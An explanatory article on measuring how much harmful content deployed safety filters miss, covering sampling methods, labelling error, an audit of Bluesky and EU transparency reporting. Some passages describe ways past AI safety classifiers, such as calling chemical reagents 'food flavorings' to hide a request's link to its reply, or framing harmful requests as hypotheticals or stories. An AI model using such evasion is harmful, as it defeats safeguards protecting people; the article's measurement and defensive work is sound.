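# Monitoring deployed safety filters: missed harmful content, drift, and training data built from failures

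## How a safety filter works and why its misses are hard to see

A safety filter is a classifier that checks content against a written policy and then passes or blocks it. Some filters add fixed rules, such as a list of banned terms. Social platforms run filters on posts and comments. Companies that offer chatbots run them on users' messages, the model's replies, or both. The model behind the filter, called the protected model, usually has its own safety training and may decline a request that the filter let through.

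The operator of a safety filter most needs to know how much harmful content gets past it, but the operator's logs do not show this. The filter records a category and a score for each message it blocks, while a harmful message it lets through looks the same in the log as a harmless one. Testing before launch gives an initial estimate of how much gets through, but that estimate can go out of date without anyone noticing as users find new phrasings and the company rewrites its policy or changes the model.

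### Policy, score, threshold and verdict

Whether a filter has made an error depends on the policy it enforces. Microsoft's documentation for the filters around its hosted AI models lists four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels from "safe" to "high", each with a definition and an example. Under violence, "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" is rated "safe", while a plan to phone in a bomb threat to a hospital is rated "high". A message in which someone describes their own thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice is rated "low". Another company could reasonably set different boundaries, and the same filter would then have different error rates on the same traffic.

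The classifier gives each piece of content a score for how likely it is to be a violation. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for its cloud customers, shows a blocked reply with a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and scores below 0.25 for hate speech, harassment and sexual content. Google sorts such scores into four bands from negligible to high, and the customer chooses the band at which blocking starts, called the threshold. The filter blocks content that scores at or above the threshold and lets the rest through.

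Content can score high without being severely harmful. The cloud version can also weigh a separate severity score, but the filters described in Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for developers who use its Gemini models directly, act only on the probability that content is harmful. In the guide's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though many readers would call the second more severe. These adjustable filters are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models; only core protections, such as those for child safety, are always on. How much harmful content an application misses therefore depends partly on whether and how its developer changed the settings.

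Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. A higher threshold makes the filter block less harmless content but let more harmful content through (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*). A company may set the threshold to meet a target for how often the filter blocks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned filters for Anthropic's Claude models to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Such a target roughly determines how often ordinary users run into the filter, but not how much harm gets through, which the researchers had to find out separately by having people attack the system.

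### Before the model, after it, or both

A filter placed before the protected model can stop a request before the model generates anything, but it has to classify the request without the reply. If the filter runs after the model, it can check the reply but may not have the request needed to interpret it. Microsoft runs both the prompt and the reply through its classifiers and lets some customers configure prompt and reply filtering separately. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its filters as versions of Claude that the company has prompted or fine-tuned for this task. Several can run at once, each checking for one type of harm.

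Anthropic used to protect its models with separate input and output filters, trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules. The rules allowed help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Attackers found ways to hide the connection between request and reply, for instance by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the replacement, a filter that reads the reply together with the request. To save compute, a lightweight first stage screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they trigger a second check rather than a refusal.

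A filter can also use two thresholds. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter called Jev in a setup that blocks high-scoring requests at the input and sends those with middling scores to the model, whose reply the filter then checks. On 720 prompts labelled harmful, the share that ended in an answer fell from 73.2% without the filter to 2.4% (17 prompts) with it. The input check also blocked 24 prompts from a set labelled safe. The experimenters could count both kinds of error because every prompt had a label, which requests in live traffic do not.

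The protected model's own refusals complicate the count. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates system-level refusals, where the request returns an error or nothing at all, from model-level refusals, where the model replies that it will not help. It detects model-level refusals by searching the start of each reply for phrases such as "I cannot". Keyword searches like this can make mistakes, and one in the Jev study counted a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. An operator who counts both kinds of refusal together may also credit the filter with stopping harmful requests that the model refused, and frequent model refusals can hide a filter's decline for a while.

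### A million messages

A filter can fail in two ways. A miss (false negative) is violating content that it passed, and an over-block (false positive) is harmless content that it blocked. Five rates describe how often each happens:

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all traffic that violates the policy.
- Recall is the share of all violating content that the filter catches.
- Precision is the share of blocked content that really violates the policy.
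- The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that the filter blocks.
- The block rate is the share of all traffic that the filter blocks, rightly or wrongly.

Precision and recall both use the number of harmful items the filter caught. Precision divides that number by the total number of items blocked, and recall divides it by the total number of harmful items, including those nobody has found.

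Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The numbers are invented, but the rarity of harm is typical. The service's filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 800 of the harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. It blocks all 10,790 flagged messages, of which 7.4% are harmful. The other 989,210 go through, and 200 of them are harmful, about one in 4,900.

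Recall might fall to 60% on a second day, for example because users have found a new way to phrase harmful requests. The table compares that day with the first and with a third, on which harmful traffic has doubled and recall has halved.

| | Recall 80%, 1,000 harmful | Recall 60%, 1,000 harmful | Recall 40%, 2,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages blocked | 800 | 600 | 800 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 9,990 | 9,990 | 9,980 |
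| All messages blocked | 10,790 | 10,590 | 10,780 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Misses | 200 | 400 | 1,200 |

Between the first day and the second, misses double, but the number of flags falls by only 1.9%. An ordinary weekend could change that number more. A rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.02% would add about 200 flags, enough to cancel the fall.

The reason is visible in the sum that makes up the block rate:

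block rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Recall affects the block rate only in proportion to prevalence, which here is one in a thousand, so losing twenty percentage points of recall lowers the block rate by just 0.02 percentage points. The drop is easier to see in a filter that rarely blocks harmless messages. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the same service would flag about 900 messages a day, and the same loss of recall would cut that to about 700, which would show on a dashboard. But the operator still could not tell whether the filter had got worse or users had started behaving better.

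Reading the flagged messages does not show how many harmful messages the filter missed either. If reviewers label every flagged message correctly, they learn that the filter caught 800 harmful messages, but that could be 80% of 1,000 or 40% of 2,000. The first and third columns of the table show almost the same results for flagged messages, including precision, yet one has six times as many misses as the other. Labels on flagged items determine the product of prevalence and recall, but not recall alone. Wei and colleagues note that a random sample of blocked content is enough to estimate precision, while estimating recall requires looking through what the filter passed. If one in 4,900 passed messages is harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them at random will most likely find none, which is why the choice of sampling method matters so much.

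Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is no better a guide. In the example it is about 99% at either level of recall, and a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.9%. Wei and colleagues show the same effect on real data. They built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it over 1.7 million labeled news-site comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter was right on nearly 95% of all comments but found only 33% of the toxic ones. Their concern was legal. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation without defining the word, so a platform could comply by reporting the 95% figure.

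Block rates from a working chatbot filter are no more informative about what it misses. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of their filter. The oldest refused the largest share of live traffic and was the easiest to break, while the hardest to break refused more than the other two. The robustness ranking rests on a small number of successful attacks, so the exact order may be partly luck, but nobody could have used the block rates to tell which filter let the most through. A low block rate does limit over-blocking. The newest version flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of live traffic, and since nearly all traffic is harmless, its false positive rate cannot be much above that.

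### Who complains

Over-blocks are easier to discover because the person blocked can notice them. A developer whose request is blocked by a Gemini filter gets an error message with a code for the reason. Someone whose post is removed can appeal, and in the EU the Digital Services Act gives them the right to do so. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own channels, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. People appeal when they believe they have a case, so the 30% is not the error rate of moderation as a whole. But through these appeals, the platforms found almost 50 million decisions that they now regard as wrong.

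Complaints can be rare even when many people are affected. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 and 398,000 appeals, about 3.5% of the number of bans. The company granted 42,000 of those appeals. These figures don't give an error rate for a filter, because bans apply to accounts rather than single messages and have several causes, including use from unsupported countries. Most people who didn't appeal may have had no case, but some probably did and switched to another service.

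Misses tend to produce even fewer reports. The person who got a harmful answer from a chatbot is often the person who asked for it, and has no reason to report it. Misses on social platforms are more likely to be reported because other people see the posts, whereas a chatbot conversation is private. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists "potentially violating content which has been left up" among the disputes that this independent body accepts about Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms, so outsiders can contest misses on those platforms.

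### How far monitoring has come

The wider practice of monitoring AI systems after release is young. The fullest survey of its problems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87. The workshops had 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a larger consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The organisers worked from notes, without recordings, and collected opinions about what is hard rather than measuring how many companies follow each practice. The report is therefore weak evidence of how well any particular filter is monitored, though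 it is the best available record of what practitioners say they lack.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers the system's quality and transparency for its users. Security monitoring looks for vulnerability to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring checks the system against laws and other rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring checks whether the system promotes human flourishing. Safety filters don't fit neatly into any of these categories. A drop in recall falls under functionality, but it belongs under security if attackers caused it. The harmful content that the filter misses may also breach the provider's terms of service, a problem that Rao and colleagues place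 under compliance. Their participants said that many organisations do not monitor for such violations at all, giving the example of child sexual abuse material made with models that others have fine-tuned.

One of the barriers under functionality is getting ground truth, meaning labels reliable enough to check a system against. Participants complained of a lack of good datasets, and a paper that Rao and colleagues quote describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". User feedback does not fill the gap. One participant expected pop-up surveys to get either no responses or responses only from unhappy users. Participants also brought up the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get, as an operator does by studying only blocked messages.

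The report offers more questions than methods on drift, a change after deployment that alters a system's error rates. One participant asked how to detect when a model has become stale. Others asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and wanted agreed limits beyond which a deviation would trigger a review. A filter's baseline would have to include recall, so the team needs labels on passed content from the start. Without them, it would have no baseline against which to detect a fall in recall from 80% to 60%. Another participant asked what happens to drift monitoring when a team acts quickly on what it finds. If a team adjusts its filter every week, the block rate will change every week, and the team will have to work out how much of the change came from the traffic and how much from its own adjustments.

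## Counting harmful content that the filter passed

An operator can't label everything a filter passed. To estimate how much harmful content the filter missed, the operator labels an audit sample, in which each item is picked with a known probability, and scales up the result. Violations are so rare that small errors in sampling or labelling can make the estimate badly wrong.

### Prevalence, miss rate and user reports

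Operators count prevalence either by item or by view. Prevalence per item is the share of posts or messages that violate the policy. In prevalence per view, each item counts as many times as people saw it:

prevalence per view = views of violating items ÷ views of all items

If a platform has 1,000 posts and 100,000 views a day, and ten of the posts violate the policy, prevalence per item is 1%. Prevalence per view is 0.1% if those ten posts got 100 views in total, but 5% if one of them went viral and they got 5,000. Prevalence per view reflects the harm done more closely, but a change to the ranking algorithm that shows violating posts to fewer people will lower it even if the filter misses as many as before. For a chatbot, the two figures hardly differ because each reply usually has one reader.

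The miss rate is the share of violating content that the filter passed, or 1 minus recall. In the earlier example of a million messages, the miss rate was 20%. Violating messages made up 0.1% of all traffic and 0.02% of the 989,210 passed messages. A sample of passed messages estimates the violating share of those messages, which is the 0.02%. Wei and colleagues call this share the "false negative rate", a name that usually means the miss rate.

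They also show how to calculate recall from this figure. Multiplying it by the number of passed messages gives the number of harmful messages the filter missed (200). Multiplying the number of blocked messages by precision gives the number it caught (7.4% of 10,790, or 800). Recall is the number caught divided by the total number of harmful messages, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.

Counting user reports is cheaper, but the count depends on who reports. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest, a platform for collecting and sharing images, has estimated prevalence per view every day for more than a year. They found that these estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, but they give no coefficient. They also note that rare categories have too few reports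 to show a trend.

### What a random sample costs

The simplest audit sample is a random draw from the passed messages. It is unbiased, but expensive when misses are rare. For a 95% interval of plus or minus a quarter of the true rate p, the number of labels needed is

n = (1.96 ÷ 0.25)² × (1 − p) ÷ p

With 200 misses among 989,210 passed messages, that comes to about 304,000 labels. At 30 seconds a message, labeling that many would take over 2,500 hours. If the sample is drawn from a single day without repeating any message, about 232,500 labels are enough because they cover a large share of the day's traffic, but that is hardly more practical.

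The squared term in the formula is about 61, which is the number of misses the sample has to contain. At a rate this low, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of misses found, and finding one takes nearly 5,000 labels. Less ambitious goals also require many labels. To have an 80% chance of noticing that misses had doubled from 200 to 400 a day, the operator would need about 117,000 labels from each of the two days. A reviewer who reads 1,000 passed messages and finds no misses can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%, or almost 3,000 misses a day.

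Common violations take far fewer labels to count than rare ones. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with news-site comments, 4.1% of the comments that the keyword filter passed were toxic. At that rate, about 2,250 labels give an interval of plus or minus 20% of the estimated rate, which puts the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

### Sampling by risk

The filter has already given every passed message a score, and misses should be more common among the higher scores. An operator can sample those messages more heavily and then correct for having done so. Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight

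w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the item's number of views and s is a risk score from a classifier. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and score affect the draw. If both are 0, every item has the same chance. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item with twice the views, or about twice the score, is twice as likely to come up. The small positive number ε keeps items with very low scores in the draw. Without it, some items might have no chance of selection, and no later correction could account for them.

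Dividing an item's weight by the sum of all weights gives p, the probability that a single draw picks that item. The operator makes a fixed number of draws and has each drawn item labelled, with Y = 1 for a violation and Y = 0 otherwise. The score plays no part in the label. Each item's contribution is then divided by its p, so that an item with ten times the chance of selection counts a tenth as much. This gives the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator, which goes back to a 1943 paper by the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz:

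estimated prevalence = Σ (C × Y ÷ p) ÷ Σ (C ÷ p)

Both sums run over the drawn items. The numerator estimates the views of violating items and the denominator estimates all views, apart from a common factor that cancels. If the operator knows the total number of views from its logs, it only has to estimate the numerator.

An example shows how much this helps. Suppose 20,000 of the 989,210 passed messages scored just under the threshold and contain 160 of the 200 misses. The other 969,210 scored well below it and contain the remaining 40. The operator can afford 10,000 labels and splits them evenly between the two groups. The standard errors in the table show how far the estimated number of misses typically is from the true number.

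| | Just under the threshold | Confidently called safe |
|---|---|---|
| Messages passed | 20,000 | 969,210 |
| Misses among them | 160 | 40 |
| Labels | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Misses found, on average | 40 | 0.2 |
| Misses that each find represents | 4 | 194 |
| Standard error, risk-weighted sample | 25 | 88 |
| Standard error, random sample of 10,000 | 126 | 63 |

In about four samples out of five, the 5,000 labels from the low-scoring group include no misses, and the estimate comes to about 160. Most of the remaining samples include one miss from that group, which counts as 194 and raises the estimate to about 354. The average over many samples is 200, the true count, but the estimate on any single day is likely to be well off.

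Near the threshold, the standard error falls from 126 to 25, and a random sample would need 25 times as many labels to match that. For the confident misses it rises from 63 to 88, because that group gets fewer labels than the 98% it would get in a random sample. The standard error of the total falls from 141 to 92. The best split, with about 22% of the labels near the threshold, would lower it to 80. So sampling by a filter's scores helps little if most of its misses have low scores. Scores from a different classifier might help if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

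Wei and colleagues tested a related method, stratified sampling, which divides content into groups by score and samples each group separately. They recommend groups of equal size. The operator labels a small pilot sample from each group and uses the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels among the groups. For this calculation, Wei and colleagues add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot sample, so that a group still gets some labels even if its pilot sample contained no violations. In the best case, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

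Uneven weights reduce precision, and statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (Σ a)² ÷ Σ a², where a = C ÷ p

If a is the same for every draw, the effective sample size equals the actual sample size. In the two-group example, the effective sample size is about 5,200 out of 10,000, even though the estimate improved. The formula measures how uneven the weights are, not how many misses are in the sample, so an operator needs to track both the effective sample size and the number of misses.

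Dobi and colleagues simulated what happens when the score has too much influence, making 10,000 draws from 300,000 synthetic items. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring items with very large correction factors dominated every estimate. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the draws. When they made the scores less accurate and kept γ at 1, the estimate stayed unbiased, but the interval was up to 63% wider. Violating items in this simulation had an average score of 0.8, against 0.2 for harmless ones. Few violating items therefore had very low scores, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

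### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest draws its sample from a stream of billions of views a day. For each item, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U) ÷ w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to get small results, so they are more likely to stay in the sample. The system never has to hold the full list in memory. It also stores where each sampled item's views came from, so a single sample can give separate estimates by country, age of the content or part of the app.

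The risk scores come from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. Content that those models blocked before anyone saw it has no views and can't enter the sample, so the models probably missed many of the violations that the sample contains. Even so, in three policy areas, the share of violations was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high in samples weighted with the scores as in samples weighted by views alone. Many of the violations that users saw must therefore have had raised scores. These ratios don't show how many had low scores, and estimates of those remain noisy.

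Pinterest labels the sample with a language model that can read images. The model receives the image or video frames, the accompanying text and an expert-reviewed description of the policy, and returns a verdict with a short reason. Before launching a measurement for a new policy, Pinterest tests the model and prompt on a gold set, a collection of items labelled by policy experts, and compares the measured prevalence with the majority votes of three human reviewers. After launch, people relabel a random part of the daily sample, and the team repeats the gold-set test with fresh items. Dobi and colleagues report that this method costs over 90% less than human review alone and produces results about 15 times faster.

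The choice of model can change the measured prevalence. On one policy's gold set, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 percentage points more of the violations than a single trained reviewer, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 points fewer. A majority vote of three model calls came within 5 points of the reviewer on that policy and within half a point on another. Human labels are also noisy: three reviewers voting together found about 3 points more than one. An update by the model's provider can change measured prevalence even if nothing on the platform has changed, so Pinterest fixes the model version where it can and tests every update on the gold sets.

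Dobi and colleagues also calculated the smallest change that the system has an 80% chance of detecting when it compares one seven-day average with another. It was 5.0% of the average prevalence in an area with 10,000 labels a day, 6.0% in one with 50,000 and 6.5% in one with 100,000. The system could detect smaller changes in the area with the fewest labels, presumably because violations are more common there or the scores are more accurate. Outsiders can't check this explanation because Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential.

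These are best-case figures because they assume errors on successive days are independent. In many policy areas, Dobi and colleagues attribute day-to-day movement more to inconsistent labelling and changing topics than to sampling error, and adding labels fixes neither problem. A single post with many views can also shift a day's estimate. When the weekly figure moves by more than the detectable change, the system alerts a member of staff. The team relabels the same items and sends the most influential violations to policy experts before it accepts the change as real.

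### When the labeller makes mistakes

So far the calculations have assumed correct labels. Suppose instead that the labeller recognises a share r of the violations and wrongly marks a share f of the harmless items as violations. These are the labeller's own recall and false positive rate, separate from the filter's. If the true prevalence is θ, the measured prevalence is

measured = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

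If true prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, measured prevalence is 0.19%. In a million items, the labeller marks 900 of the 1,000 violations but also 999 harmless items, so more than half of the apparent violations are false. Reducing recall to 50% only lowers measured prevalence to 0.15%, which is still too high. With 90% recall and the same false positive rate, measured prevalence is too high whenever true prevalence is below about 1%.

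Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (measured − f) ÷ (r − f)

The subtraction removes the expected false alarms, and the division makes up for the violations that the labeller overlooked.

Labelling errors distort a count of misses even more, because violations are rarer in passed content than in all traffic. If the same labeller read all 989,210 passed messages from the example, it would mark 180 of the 200 misses and about 989 harmless messages, 1,169 in total. On a day with twice as many misses, 400, it would mark about 1,349 messages, an increase of only 15%.

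The correction works only if the operator knows f precisely. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless messages and find that the labeller marked ten of them as harmful. The best estimate of f is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. At the low end, the corrected number of misses is about 770, and at the high end it is negative. Dobi and colleagues therefore spend most of their validation effort on harmless items and tune their prompts mainly to avoid false positives. They draw the validation items with the same probabilities as the main sample, since the labeller may do worse on widely viewed or risky content. They normally publish the uncorrected figure, and apply the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence or when the labeller's disagreement with human reviewers is nearly as large as the changes they want to detect.

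Another option is to have a classifier flag possible violations and people check them, which removes most false positives. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) did this in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* for 97 of the most popular communities on Reddit. They tuned their classifiers to a recall of 99%, accepting many false alarms, and paid crowd workers to check a sample of the flagged comments against eight norms that most communities share, such as rules against personal attacks and bigotry. Moderators had removed about one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and 2017, and about one in ten in December 2020. The true shares may be lower, because the classifiers learned from comments that moderators had removed and may overlook violations that moderators rarely notice. On the other hand, some communities deliberately allow content these norms forbid.

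### An outside audit of Bluesky

Platforms rarely let outsiders sample what their filters passed. The social network Bluesky is an exception because it publishes its posts and the labels that its moderation service attaches to them. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides a labelled post, shows a warning or only displays the label. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and 1,000 random posts from 2025. Two of the researchers judged each post safe or unsafe under Bluesky's published policy. They agreed on 91% of the posts, and a third researcher settled the rest.

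The researchers judged 837 of the 1,000 labelled posts unsafe, a precision of 0.837. The sample contained about 111 posts from each of nine categories, so each category has about the same weight in that figure. Pornography accounts for about 70% of Bluesky's labels in those categories, and the researchers agreed with every pornography label in the sample. They agreed with only 51% of the "rude" labels, which make up 2% of the total. Weighting each category by its number of labels raises precision to about 0.95.

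In the random sample, the researchers found 27 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky had labelled six, a recall of 0.222. With only 27 unsafe posts, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.11 to 0.41. To narrow it to plus or minus 5 percentage points, they would have needed about 265 unsafe posts, which at this prevalence would mean reading nearly 10,000 random posts.

The overall figure also combines automated and human moderation. Bluesky's software applies most labels for sexual content, gore and self-harm, typically within seconds. Human moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, often more than a week after the post and mostly to posts that someone reported. The software caught six of the ten unsafe posts in its categories, a recall of 0.6 with an interval from 0.31 to 0.83. The moderators had labelled none of the other 17. The recall of 0.6 is the relevant figure for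 judging the automated filter, but its interval is wide enough to fit either a fairly good filter or a poor one.

Singh and colleagues then looked into why the software misses images. A commercial classifier from the company Hive scores each image for about a hundred visual concepts, and a set of rules called Automod turns some of these scores into labels. For example, one rule applies the self-harm label when the matching score reaches 0.96. For each of 336 labelled images, the researchers searched 40 million posts for the most similar unlabelled image. They ran both sets through Hive's classifier and the version of Automod that Bluesky had published in 2024. The live system's current rules are not public, but this copy flagged 93% of the labelled images, so it was a good stand-in.

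Of the 336 unlabelled images, 289 also passed the copy, and the researchers judged 36 of those unsafe. In 22 of these cases, a score that Automod uses was at least 0.55 but below its threshold. The typical shortfall was 0.07 or 0.08 for images of people in underwear, where the threshold is 0.98, and 0.21 for self-harm. In the other 14 cases, none of the scores that Automod uses came near its threshold, but Hive had given a score of at least 0.80 for a concept that no rule covers, such as "general suggestive" or "cleavage".

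Lower thresholds would catch some of the 22 images but would also cause more over-blocks. They would not catch the 14, which need a new rule. Sampling by risk would also miss images like those 14 if the risk score came only from the concepts that Automod uses. Adding Hive's unused scores would be an easy remedy, since Bluesky already receives them.

The 36 images, 10.7% of the 336, don't support a lower bound on how much recall the software loses, though the researchers treat them as one. Recall is a share of all unsafe images, and most of the 336 were safe. The researchers also chose the 336 for their resemblance to labelled images, so they aren't representative of what Bluesky passes and can't show how common misses are. Similarity search is still a good way to collect misses.

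All of these figures depend on how the auditors read the policy. Bluesky describes its label for sexual images in only a few words, and the company may have decided that a suggestive photo of a clothed person needs no label. In that case, the missing rules are a policy choice. The auditors also read each post without the conversation around it. They agreed with Bluesky on 91% of the labelled posts that started a thread but on only 72% of the labelled replies, and they noted needing more context for many replies. Bluesky may also have removed some harmful posts before the auditors collected their data, in which case its true recall is higher than the audit suggests.

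### What EU law asks platforms to report

Wei and colleagues argued that the undefined "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act should mean precision and recall, when a draft of the reporting template required only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), require platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system and describe how they calculated them. Very large platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. Platforms must also report a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views.

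The rules don't specify which content a platform tests its systems on or who decides the correct labels. They also ask for recall "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense if taken literally, because recall also depends on what the system left up. Precision and recall are now mandatory, so Max Davy overstates the problem in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* when he argues that the template did not address the definitions of metrics at all. But he is right that the definitions do little to make the results comparable.

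Davy, a former data scientist on the safety team at the design company Canva, also shows why counts of removals are a poor substitute. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of it, or Meta's systems might have caught more or started to over-block. Appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, which points to at least some over-blocking. Davy could not determine more without a figure for precision.

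The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025 and were due at the end of February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), people can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. The accuracy figures are harder to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles them for eight large platforms and reports near-perfect scores with a few striking exceptions. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages.

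The scores themselves give a clue to how platforms tested their systems. If a platform calculated all three on the same labelled items, they determine what share of those items violated the policy:

violating share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

The numerator is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The denominator is the number of wrong verdicts (misses plus over-blocks) per violating item. The last column of the table applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

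| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | over 100% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
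| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |

Snapchat's three figures can't come from a single set of items, perhaps because they are averages over several systems. The same may be true of other platforms. But if the figures for TikTok, X and Pinterest each come from a single set, they imply that most of the items tested were violations, which is far from true of ordinary traffic. These platforms most likely tested on content that their systems or users had already flagged, so their recall figures would leave out violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's low reported recall may therefore reflect a more representative test rather than a worse filter.

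The strangest figure is YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for user content, which would mean that its systems miss more than 99% of violations. For advertisements, YouTube reports a recall of 0.9996. The difference probably comes more from how YouTube counted than from how well its filters work.

Davy sees two ways to get better figures for the largest platforms. Regulators could expect evidence such as precision and recall in the yearly risk assessments that these companies must publish. Independent researchers can also apply for access to internal data under Article 40 of the Act. If a platform gave them a random sample of the posts it had left up, they could estimate its recall as Singh and colleagues did for Bluesky.

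## Harm expressed in indirect wording

Many harmful messages score too low for risk-based sampling to find them efficiently, because the writer implies the harmful aim instead of stating it. A writer can present a harmful request as a hypothetical question or a scene in a story, or insult someone through irony or a code word. An informed reader can still work out the aim of such a message from its text alone.

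Context-dependent harm differs from indirect wording because the verdict depends on something outside the message, such as an earlier turn. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction within implicit hate speech. Understanding a joke that alludes to the slave trade requires knowing the history, while a comment calling a woman brave for wearing an outfit could be praise or mockery. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a filter of the same name, lists both kinds of harm among the filter's misses. Some of the missed requests contain no harm-related keywords, and others are harmless on their own but harmful in their conversation. Better training could help with the indirect requests, but GLiGuard cannot detect the context-dependent ones because it processes each prompt separately.

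### Datasets of implied hate

Research on indirect wording began with hate speech, where the training data was part of the problem. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most earlier datasets started from searches for slurs or openly hateful phrases. They collected tweets from US hate groups, removed those with explicit keywords and had people label the rest, which gave 22,584 labelled tweets. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 55 out of 100 when telling implicit hate from harmless tweets. The best classifier trained on the new data scored 70.

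The researchers then read 100 of that classifier's misses. A quarter depended on how the tweet framed a person or group, and 19% on an implied link between two statements, each harmless by itself. Coded symbols accounted for only 15%, so a longer list of banned terms would have caught few of the misses.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related error. Classifiers had learned to treat any mention of a minority group as a sign of toxicity, so they blocked harmless statements about these groups and missed insults in polite language. The researchers had the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 groups, 98.2% of them without profanity or slurs. About half the statements on each group are toxic, so a classifier can't tell whether a statement is toxic from the group it mentions. Training on these statements improved existing classifiers by 7 to 19%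 on three sets of human-written text.

Since then, classifiers have improved most on data they were not trained on. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) trained newer language models on *Latent Hatred*. The models beat the previous best F1 score by 1.1 points on that dataset's test set, but raised it from 64.5 to 84.8 on ToxiGen. Doubtful labels may be holding back the *Latent Hatred* score, since some posts labelled harmless looked plainly hateful to the researchers. Other errors came from missing background knowledge, such as what the alt-right is.

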